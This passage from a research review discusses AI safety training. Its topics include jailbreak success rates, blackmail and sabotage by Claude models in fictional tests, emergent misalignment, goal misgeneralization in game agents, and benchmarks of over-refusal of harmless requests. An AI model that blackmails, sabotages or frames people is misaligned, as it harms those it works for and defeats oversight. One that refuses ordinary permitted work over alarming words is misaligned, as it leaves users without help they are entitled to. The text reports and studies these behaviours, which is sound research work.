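If bare refusals teach a model little more than the wording of a refusal, training it on the reasons for refusing might help it handle new cases. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) argues for this approach. It reports that models trained on direct refusals cope poorly with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and that models trained to reason from written guidelines cope better. The refusal-trained models also did better when the researchers sampled more answers from them, which suggests that they had relevant knowledge but didn't use it reliably.

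*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the approaches on the same 500 requests. One version of each model learned to give a bare refusal, another to reason from detailed safety rules, and a third to reason from a short principle with example cases. The table shows how often two kinds of jailbreak succeeded. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewording the request, and in PAP, the request comes with a misleading justification.

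| Model and attack | No extra training | Bare refusals | Detailed rules | Principle and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, PAIR | 44.4% | 37.1% | 38.0% | 30.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, PAP | 19.4% | 9.0% | 15.0% | 12.2% |
| Deepthought-8B, PAIR | 84.0% | 51.4% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Deepthought-8B, PAP | 48.7% | 6.1% | 39.7% | 31.1% |

Cases did better than detailed rules in all four rows, but bare refusals did best in three of them, by a wide margin in Deepthought-8B. Jin and colleagues found that bare refusals also made the models much less helpful on safe requests, so some of the resistance to attacks was probably indiscriminate. The attacks mostly change how a request looks, which puts them on the second step of the ladder, and the comparison doesn't hold out any category of harm.

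Written rules don't guarantee attention to harm either. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that was trained to reason over safety policies but refused a harmless prompt because it contained the word "weed". Kim and Kim found that replacing stock refusals with explanations can reduce such mistakes. When they added a stock refusal only to training answers about requests containing a particular word, such as "steal", the model became less willing to answer harmless questions with that word, but its willingness to answer others changed little.

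The best evidence that teaching a model reasons helps comes from tests of its own misconduct rather than its refusals. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of them. Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in very similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for the conduct, the rate fell to about 3%, and more of this data reduced it to about 1%.

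A smaller dataset, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the model gave advice, did equally well despite being much less like the test. It had 3 million tokens, about 1/28 as many as the largest dataset of situations similar to the test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%. The rewriting may have improved more than the reasons, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reasons.

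Kutasov and colleagues also give an example of why a test's distance from training matters. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had trained on imitations of the blackmail test and almost never committed blackmail in it. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the imitations.

A similar idea failed at OpenAI. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training one copy of a model on about 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well and why they avoided behaving badly, and another copy on documents about AI systems that behaved badly. The two copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. They scored about the same on most tests in ordinary conversation, and neither differed clearly from a model that had seen no such documents on tests where the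 model acted as an agent.

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents. Training on texts about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The two companies used different models, texts and later training, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. Training on reasons can generalize better than training on demonstrations, but including reasons doesn't guarantee that it will.

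### When narrow training spreads

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned on one harmful task can start giving harmful answers to ordinary questions on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. If teaching a model to give bad medical advice also changes its answers about money or power, the model presumably represents these kinds of harm in partly the same way. That would indirectly support the idea that it has a general concept of harm.

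Orgad and colleagues looked for the shared part by setting weights to zero. They estimated each weight's contribution to a harmful answer from

I = W × (∂L / ∂W)

where W is the weight and L is the model's loss on that answer, which is lower the more readily the model produces it. A strongly negative I means that removing the weight should make the harmful answer less likely. They spared weights that mattered for harmless tasks.

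They first applied this to models jailbroken into complying with harmful requests. Removing about one weight in 100,000, or fewer, greatly reduced harmful answers. Removing weights identified from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even after the researchers had excluded overlapping requests. This is a leave-one-category-out result, but it concerns producing harmful content, not recognizing it. The altered models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks, so they don't use the shared weights to detect harm.

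To study emergent misalignment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. They identified the weights that contributed to bad answers in one subject, removed them from the original model, and then fine-tuned it on the same subject or another. The model still learned to give the bad advice, but the behaviour spread less to other subjects. This reduction usually occurred even when the removed weights came from a different subject than the fine-tuning data. Removing random weights did not reduce the spread.

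The main alternative explanation is that the model learns a character. Text by a reckless or malicious writer tends to be bad in many ways, so a model trained on bad medical advice may become more likely to write like that sort of person. Orgad and colleagues cite earlier work that linked emergent misalignment to "persona features" inside models. Learning a character would make harmful behaviour spread across subjects even if the model had no general concept of harm. It could also explain OpenAI's opposite result, in which training a model on beneficial traits improved seemingly unrelated behaviour.

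Orgad and colleagues found that removing the weights behind compliance with harmful requests did not reduce emergent misalignment, which counts somewhat against a single representation of harm. Asking the fine-tuned model to judge its own bad advice could further test the alternative, that the model has taken on a reckless character. Such a model could still label the advice harmful, whereas a model whose general idea of harm had changed should tend to call it safe.

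## How varied must training be before location stops working as a cue?

On the first view, designers should vary any cue that the generator keeps fixed, but on the second view, they may not know which cue to vary. This disagreement would matter less if a few exceptions in training always stopped a model from relying on a cue. With ordinary training, between about 1% and 10% of levels have had to be exceptions in the games researchers have tried, and those games tested goals, not hazards.

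### The moved coin

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. The layout, enemies and obstacles changed from level to level, but the coin was always at the far right end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the right end, generally ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same experiment to explain the idea.

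An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would touch the coin if the coin were invisible. The trained agent touched the coin more often than that, so it may not have ignored it completely. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds, and their agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

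Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent was heading for by making the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached it, so "go right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". But its value estimate was highest just before it passed through the wall, and across 950 images a visible coin made no discernible difference to that estimate. The agent's moves and its value estimate therefore depended on different substitutes for the coin.

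The agent may not even have represented the coin internally. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to decide when a CoinRun agent should ask an expert for its next move. Given the raw picture, this network asked for help 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with it absent. Given only the agent's internal features, it asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. Their evidence is indirect, since asking near ledges worked well and the network may not have needed information about the coin. Probing the agent's features for the coin would be a more direct test. If they are right, a probe might also find no representation of a hazard that never moved in training.

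Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. They did not test shares between zero and 2%, so even fewer exceptions might have been enough.

Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position differently, placing it somewhere in the last 20% of every training level. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere in a level, including far to the left of any coin it had trained on.

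It was harder to stop an agent from relying on location in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained mice with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Mice trained on larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still relied on location unless the training region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the corner was already an unreliable guide to the cheese in smaller regions.

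The two games may differ in how much reward an agent loses by following the old rule. A character that runs right without aiming for the coin can jump over it and get no reward. A mouse that heads for the corner at least ends up near the cheese, so the corner remains a useful cue even when the cheese isn't exactly there.

### The obstacles had moved all along

During training, the CoinRun agent saw obstacles in varying positions but the coin always in the same place. It later avoided obstacles in new places but ignored the coin when it was moved. This supports a narrow version of the first view, in which variety teaches an agent only about the features that vary. It also fits the diversity hypothesis, since the 100,000 levels made the agent good at getting past obstacles but gave it no reason to look for the coin.

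The comparison is suggestive but not controlled, because obstacles and coins also differ in other ways. Obstacles stand between the agent and the right end of the level, so an agent that has only learned to go right needs to avoid them as much as one that has learned to seek the coin. To isolate the effect of variation, a researcher would also have to train agents with a moving coin and fixed obstacles.

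CoinRun scores are also a weak measure of how well an agent avoids obstacles. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a simple program that chose randomly among ways of moving right, including jumping. It got the displaced coin in 55.5% of levels, compared with 59.1% for a trained agent. They think the difference could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. If so, a skill that the comparison depends on added only 3.6 percentage points to the score, and counting deaths would show it much better.

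*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent on DistShift, a grid game in which the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The agent's policy was a readable decision tree, which already showed that the agent had not learned the general task. When the goal and lava changed position, the agent got stuck, confirming that it depended on the training layout. But an agent that gets stuck may never reach the lava's new position, so the test doesn't show whether it would have stepped in.

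Shah and colleagues tested a response to danger more directly in a game with monsters. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In a 200-step test, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it should have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and it stopped seeking shields once the monsters were gone.

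So an agent can also tie protective behaviour to a condition that never changed in training. In this case the mistake only made the agent needlessly cautious.

### How a wrong rule passes training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain formally why rare exceptions may not correct an agent. Let R be the intended goal and R̃ a proxy goal. In the lava grid, R could be "reach the green cell without touching lava" and R̃ "reach the green cell without touching the usual lava cell". V_R(π; θ) is the average return of policy π in level θ when R determines the rewards.

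A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one:

argmax V_R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V_R(π; θ)

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the highest possible return for the intended goal. A grid with lava on the agent's usual detour is distinguishing, while a grid with lava in its usual cell is non-distinguishing. Training on a non-distinguishing level never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy goal perfectly.

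Suppose a fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of levels in later use are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Returns run from 0 to 1, and training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible. Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is best for the proxy goal in later use and satisfies both

V_R(π; training) ≥ best training return − ε

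V_R(π; later use) < best return in later use − βC

In other words, an agent can pass training while pursuing the wrong goal, and then do badly once distinguishing levels become common.

For example, suppose the lava is out of its usual place in 1% of training levels, always on the agent's detour, and training stops within 2% of the best return. Count a safe arrival as 1 and a death as 0, and ignore small differences in route length. An agent that avoids only the usual cell earns

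0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

The best possible average is 1, so any agent that averages at least 0.98 passes, including this one. If the lava is on the detour in half the levels after training, this agent dies in half of them.

The example assumes the best case for the designer, in which every displaced patch of lava lies in the agent's path. If the generator instead chooses at random among the other 22 cells, only five of which are on the detour, the agent dies in 23% of the levels with displaced lava. Nearly 9% of training levels could then contain displaced lava before the agent's average return fell by more than 0.02. Moving the lava in 5% of levels may therefore correct the agent much less than that figure suggests.

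Theorem 1 shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. An agent may learn to recognize lava from very few exceptions, or from none, if its network is biased toward that solution.

### Searching for levels where the agent does badly

One way to make rare exceptions count is to replay them more often. Nobody has to know the agent's wrong rule in advance to do this, because a program can look for levels in which the agent does much worse than it could. The shortfall is called regret:

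G(π; θ) = [highest possible return in θ] − V_R(π; θ)

The table shows this calculation for the place-rule agent in the five-by-five grid, with the same goal reward and discount as before and no reward or penalty for dying.

| Position of the lava | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cell | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 |
| A top corner | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| On the detour, one cell above the usual one | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
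| Both cells next to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A level designer that selects for high regret will choose the grid with lava on the detour, even if the ordinary generator almost never produces it. The agent dies there repeatedly until it learns to respond to the lava. Its regret on that grid then disappears, and the designer has to find another weakness.

The last row shows why the designer shouldn't simply look for the lowest return. No agent can reach a goal sealed off by lava, so an agent learns nothing from training on that grid. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a designer that sought low returns in a maze game. In most runs, about 80% of its stored levels were unsolvable, compared with 18% of those from the ordinary generator, and the agents failed even on familiar kinds of level.

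Minimax-regret training looks for a policy whose regret is as low as possible in the worst case:

min over π of [max over Λ of G(π; Λ)]

Here Λ is any mix of the levels that the designer can produce. Theorem 2 states that a policy within ε of this minimum also earns within ε of the best return on any such mix:

V_R(π; Λ) ≥ best return on Λ − ε

The guarantee doesn't depend on the fraction α, so it holds however rare the distinguishing levels were in the original training mix. In the proof, the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero because a policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly. The trained policy's regret is then at most ε on every mix, including the one it meets in later use.

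The guarantee covers only levels the designer can produce. If the designer can move lava but can't recolour it or add pits, training can stop the agent from relying on location, but the agent may still rely on the colour red, and the guarantee doesn't cover pits. The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything that matters. If lava turns blue and nothing else marks it as lava, no policy can avoid regret on every level, and the bound becomes looser.

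### What happened in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three maze games. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests but earns reward only for the chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key helps. The test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

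The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With plain randomization, the mice pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key games until that share reached about 10%. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The mice still did well on ordinary levels, so their low scores came from their goals, not from a lack of skill.

They compared this with two regret-seeking methods. One keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also adds slightly altered copies of stored levels. In the corner game, both worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some versions worked with fewer. The strongest version combined ACCEL with a program that calculated each maze's exact best possible return. It remained robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to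 one in 100,000.

Without that program, the designer has to estimate the best possible return. The researchers used the highest score any attempt at the level had achieved, which works badly in the key game because the agent rarely scores highly by luck when a test level has only three chests. The estimate is then too low, so the regret looks small and the designer neglects the levels that matter. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than plain randomization. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) also report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels. Their new estimate did better in their own tests, and trying it on the key game would show whether it fixes this failure too.

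The method can also fail if the designer never encounters a distinguishing level. When the ordinary generator produced none, and the edits could change walls but not move the cheese, ACCEL had no distinguishing level to copy. When the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese freely, it prevented the problem even without any distinguishing levels from the generator. Some agents also did poorly at particular cheese positions, although they managed most others.

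Longer training helped plain randomization a little. In the dish game, training beyond 200 million steps eventually produced the right behaviour when one level in 1,000 was distinguishing. This fits Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce ε. When distinguishing levels were rarer, plain randomization still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-seeking methods did after 200 million.

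How many exceptions an agent needs also depends on how noticeable the cue is. In the main dish experiment, the agent's input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's once. When the input showed each only once, even plain randomization was fairly robust with few exceptions in training, and showing the dish more often made the agent much more likely to pursue it. The 1% and 10% thresholds are therefore specific to particular games. If an agent can detect a warning sign beside lava more easily than the lava itself, it may need many more levels in which the two appear apart.

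The order of training may also matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Most trained on one goal object and then another. The researchers tested which object each agent chose from 276 pairs, many of which included objects it had never trained on. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents also learned less about the new one. If location works the same way, adding displaced lava after an agent has memorized a place could be less effective than including it from the start. The experiment tested colour and shape, so this remains a guess.

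### When the exceptions or the rewards are missing

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make two assumptions that are harder to meet for real hazards than for cheese. The first is that the designer can generate distinguishing levels, even without knowing in advance which levels those will be. Moving lava in a simulator is easy, but simulating an unfamiliar industrial accident may not be.

The second is that the reward is correct in those levels. If the person who wrote the reward forgot to penalize lava, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, an agent that drives through lava may have zero regret. A method that selects levels for high regret would then discard the level that could have taught the agent to avoid lava.

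Armstrong and colleagues tried a different remedy with their ACE agent. After ordinary CoinRun training, the agent explored 50 levels with displaced coins and received no reward there. The ACE algorithm compared the agent's observations there with its earlier experience and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end of the level and one for getting the coin. A person chose between them by looking at two example pictures. The agent then trained on its own estimate of the chosen reward and got the coin in 71.7% of new levels. A version that pursued the average of both candidates, without the human choice, got it in 65.4%.

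These results improve on 59.1%, though the program that only moved right already got 55.5%. The algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard for others to find out why it works. It still needs levels where the coin is away from the right end, so it relaxes the assumption about rewards but not the one about levels.

### A moved-lava experiment

Researchers could test whether the coin result applies to hazards by fixing the location of a hazard in CoinRun instead of the coin's. The lava would stay in one place during training, while the goal and starting point changed in every level. A second hazard, such as pits, would appear in random places. In half of the runs, the pits would stay in one place and the lava would be placed randomly, so that a difference between them couldn't come from one being easier to see. Touching either hazard would end the episode with a clear penalty.

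Separate groups of agents would train with the lava moved from its usual location in 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 100% of levels. At each percentage, one group would use plain randomization and another a regret-seeking designer, and both would train for the same number of steps. Each group would need many random seeds.

The test would put lava across the shortest route in a new place, keeping its usual appearance and leaving a safe way around it. The researchers would count lava deaths separately from pit deaths and timeouts. They would then run the same levels with the lava invisible but still deadly, like the invisible coin, to measure how often each agent survives by luck. They would also replace the lava in its usual place with ordinary floor and count needless detours.

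If the agents whose lava never moved in training avoid pits but die in displaced lava as often as they do in invisible lava, that would be strong evidence that the coin result carries over to hazards. It would also suggest that learning to avoid one hazard wherever it appears doesn't teach an agent to recognize another whose location was fixed. If they avoid the displaced lava, learning from harm must differ in some way from learning to reach a goal, and fixed hazards would be less worrying than the coin result suggests. The groups whose lava sometimes moved would show how many exceptions to the usual placement are needed to bring lava deaths down to the rate of agents trained with lava everywhere.

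## Do language models refuse harm or alarming words?

A tester can check whether a model refuses harm or the alarming words that went with harm in training by editing one part of a request and keeping the rest fixed, as with the edited game scenes. In the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?", replacing "kill" with "end" keeps the meaning the same, so if a model refuses only the version with "kill", it is responding to the word. Replacing the process with a person instead keeps the word but makes the request harmful, so a model that refuses only the harmful version is responding to more than "kill".

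Text is harder to edit cleanly than a grid because few synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "Person" next to "kill" is also a strong cue by itself, so a model could handle the edited question correctly with a list of forbidden word pairs.

### XSTest

To build XSTest, Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones, 25 for each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech, violence in games or films, and questions about history. They then made small edits that kept most of the words but turned the questions into 200 clearly harmful ones. There are fewer harmful questions because some are the counterpart of two harmless ones.

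The harmful questions expose models that simply answer everything. The table shows the share of questions that models from 2023 fully refused.

| Model | Harmless questions | Harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original instructions | 38% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no instructions | 14% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no instructions | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety instructions | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

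Röttger and colleagues suspect that these models are oversensitive to certain words, which they call "lexical overfitting". A model that went only by words would refuse harmless and harmful questions about equally often, because both contain the alarming words. But even Llama 2 with its original instructions refused the harmful questions 61.5 percentage points more often, so alarming words made it more likely to refuse but did not alone determine whether it did.

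How strongly the models refused depended on the type of question. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about violence in games, sport and similar settings. For figures of speech, it fully refused only 12% but partly refused another 68%. In these partial refusals, it typically objected to the literal meaning and then answered the intended question. When asked about killing time at an airport, for example, it warned against harmful activities, then suggested ways to pass the time. GPT-4's false refusals came almost entirely from questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. These refusals may reflect a strict privacy rule as much as a reaction to alarming words.

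XSTest can't show how a model treats harm described in plain words, because nearly all its questions, harmful or not, use alarming vocabulary. It therefore covers only half of a design that crosses harm with alarming wording. Röttger and colleagues also warn that XSTest can reveal specific weaknesses, but a good score doesn't show that a model is strong in general. The questions are short, written in English, and asked without any earlier conversation.

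### OR-Bench

By 2024, strong models could answer nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of harder ones for *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safeguards, write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrite each one as five harmless requests that models might still refuse. They told Mixtral to avoid fictional settings and giveaway words such as "safe". Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was harmless.

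The resulting dataset has 80,000 harmless requests and 600 harmful ones for comparison. A hard subset consists of about 1,000 of the harmless requests that at least three leading models had refused.

The hard subset has a weakness that comes from how it was chosen. In a comparison with expert labels, the voting models passed 16% of harmful requests as harmless. Cui and colleagues work through an example in which 100 of 1,000 rewrites are still harmful:

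share of passed requests that are harmful = (100 × 0.16) / (900 × 0.96 + 100 × 0.16) = 1.8%

An error rate of 1.8% across 80,000 requests would leave about 1,450 harmful ones in the dataset, more than the whole hard subset contains. The paper says the true share is lower because fewer than 10% of the rewrites were harmful to begin with. But picking out the requests that several models refused would tend to collect the harmful ones, so some refusals on the hard subset may be correct.

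Other refusals are debatable. For example, strong models refused a request for "legitimate ways to protect my assets from being discovered". A model might refuse this because it has learned to avoid talk of hidden assets, or because it has reasonably inferred that the user could be hiding money from a creditor.

Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Successive versions of GPT-3.5-turbo followed the same pattern. Their refusal rate on the hard subset of harmless requests fell from 57% to 13%, but the last version refused only 62% of harmful requests. Models that refuse because of alarming words would produce this pattern. Models that judge harm imperfectly and refuse when their estimate passes a threshold would too, because lowering the threshold increases both kinds of refusal, so we can't tell from the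 correlation which explanation is correct.

### Refusal rates in 2025 and 2026 models

Current models refuse very few of XSTest's harmless questions. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent several public test sets to six models in August 2026, with one attempt per request. Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both labelled it as one. StrongREJECT, in the last column, is a set of 313 harmful requests.

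| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench hard subset (harmless) | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 94.9% |

The models rank in almost the same order in the last two columns, so the link that Cui and colleagues found persists. The figures exclude requests that a company's filter stopped, because a filter is a separate classifier and its decisions are not evidence of what the model has learned. This exclusion matters most for Opus 5, whose filter stopped another 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench requests, nearly three times as many as the model itself refused, and another 16.3% of the StrongREJECT requests. Counting refused and filtered requests together would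 put Opus 5 close to GPT-5 mini.

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (November 2026), models without special instructions fully refused between 1% and 11% of XSTest's harmless questions. Giving them the identity of a tax evader sharply raised the rate of full refusals on the same questions.

Developers have had XSTest since 2023, so recent models may have trained on questions like it. *SSP-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating new requests. Gemini 3 answered all of the harmless ones but responded safely to only 55.5% of the harmful ones. Qwen3.5-27B answered 83.9% of the harmless requests and responded safely to 99.1% of the harmful ones. A Claude 4.5 model did well on both, with 96.8% and 93.2%, as did GPT-5, with 92.8% and 96.9%. *SSP-Bench* concludes that models can only shift between complying more and refusing more, because harmful and harmless requests share too many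 surface features for current training to separate them. But if the two sets do share those features, the Claude model and GPT-5 could hardly have done well on both by relying on surface features alone.

Models that pass XSTest can still refuse a request because of its subject. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biology research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused the harmless requests in 55 of 60 trials and the borderline ones in all 60. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the medical exam questions in MedQA, while three other models refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any of the text-based tests. Refusal counts don't distinguish refusals by the model from refusals by a filter.

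Refusals can also depend on the order of the options in a question, which is even less relevant to harm. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In one task, a safety filter refused 89% of attempts when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain outcome came first. Swapping the options can't make a request more dangerous, so the difference shows that filters can respond to irrelevant cues too.

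### What one word can do

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of single words in eight open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. An added word raised refusal by 10 to 49 points on requests from a pool labelled harmful, so some of the extra refusals were correct even though the word caused them. A smaller test with Qwen3.5-4B used 20 harmless requests that the model almost never refused. Adding one of ten alarming words raised refusal by 37 points compared with adding a neutral word.

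Qwen3.5-4B could identify a word that didn't belong in a request when asked, but didn't use that ability when it answered the request. In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the model in a separate chat to name the stray word, and kept only the cases where it did so with a probability above 90%. The refusal rate still rose by 31 points when the word came at the start of the request, 19 in the middle and 33 at the end. In the test with harmless requests, 98.6% of the refusals treated the added word as part of what the user wanted.

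This makes the result less damning. A librarian asked a question about bread that ended in the word "bomb" might also wonder what the person wanted. The model may be treating the word as evidence of the user's purpose, which is poor judgement but not quite the same as reacting to the word automatically.

Replacing a word avoids the problem because the request still reads naturally. Zhang and colleagues took harmless requests from OR-Bench's hard subset that a model had refused, and swapped one ordinary word in each for a synonym without harmful associations. An independent judge checked that the meaning stayed the same. The swap reduced refusal by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model, while swapping a word that seemed to have no influence changed it by at most 2 points. The researchers chose the influential words by measuring their effect inside a model, so 28 points is closer to the maximum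 effect of one word than to the typical effect.

They also looked for what alarming words have in common inside a model. They combined 96 requests with 24 pairs of words, each consisting of an alarming word and a neutral one of the same length. For request p and word pair w, they recorded the hidden state h just before the reply began, once with each word, and subtracted:

D(p, w) = h(alarming word) − h(neutral word)

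The subtraction removes whatever comes from the request itself or from the mere presence of an extra word. They then split each difference into four parts:

D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

Here μ is the average shift over all requests and words, A(p) is what request p adds to it, B(w) is what word pair w adds, and I(p, w) is the part that depends on their combination. In Qwen3.5-4B, the shared part μ made up 30% of the total squared length, the requests 32% and the words only 15%. Different words therefore shift the model in much the same direction. For unseen requests with unseen words, 95% of the shifts also pointed that way.

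Steering confirmed that the direction affects behaviour. Adding it to requests with no alarming word raised refusal by 4 to 39 points across the eight models, whereas random directions of the same size changed refusal by no more than 2 points. However, the words that register as alarming vary between models. When Zhang and colleagues ranked a large vocabulary by each word's shift along the direction, Qwen3.5-4B's ranking correlated with those of the other models at 0.36 to 0.76. A test with a fixed list of words may therefore miss some of what a particular model reacts to.

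This crossed design varies the request and the added word, but not whether the request is harmful. It isolates the effect of words well, but doesn't show how large that effect is compared with the effect of harm.

### How refusal training creates the cue

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced false refusals to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. A request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". Refusal training pairs the whole request with a refusal, and that example doesn't show which part warranted it.

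To test this, they used GPT-4o to remove the harm from each training request and keep the rest. A request about stealing files from a locked cabinet became one about retrieving documents from a cabinet "legally and securely". They checked that GPT-4o would answer the cleaned request, then reworded it in three steps, each further from the original. The last version of the cabinet request asks only how to obtain documents safely in an office.

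They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 whose safeguards someone had removed, using harmful requests with refusals and about 22,000 ordinary instructions with answers. The training loss was a weighted sum:

L = α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests)

The table shows how often the model refused the cleaned requests with α at 0.2.

| Request | Before tuning | After tuning |
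|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, the rest kept | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| Reworded further | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Only the general idea kept | 2.0% | 45.4% |

None of these requests is harmful, so a model that had learned only to avoid harm would refuse few of them in any row. Refusal depended on how closely the wording followed the training data, as expected if the model had memorized which wording to avoid. The last row suggests that tuning also made the model more likely to refuse in general, because it refused 45% of the requests even when little of the original wording was left, far more than before tuning. With no harmless examples in training (α = 1), it refused every cleaned request in the top row.

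The tuned model even refused about 96% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths word problems. Alarming words can't explain this, because the problems have hardly any. The model may have learned to tell the two sources of training data apart, answering whatever looked like the ordinary instructions and refusing much of the rest. A Qwen2.5 model with the same training refused only 30% of the problems.

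Xue and colleagues then replaced the ordinary instructions with 248 harmless examples built from the cleaned requests, so the same phrases now appeared in harmful requests that were refused and harmless requests that were answered. The table shows the Llama model's results.

| Measure | Before tuning | Tuned with ordinary instructions | Tuned with 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
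| Hard OR-Bench requests refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Fewer than 250 matched examples had a much larger effect than 22,000 others because they broke the link between the phrases and the refusals. They serve the same purpose as the levels where the lava or cheese was moved. López-Ávila and colleagues got a similar benefit from pairs of political requests that differed only in intent. But with the matched examples, the model still refused most of the hard OR-Bench requests, and it let through more of the harmful ones.

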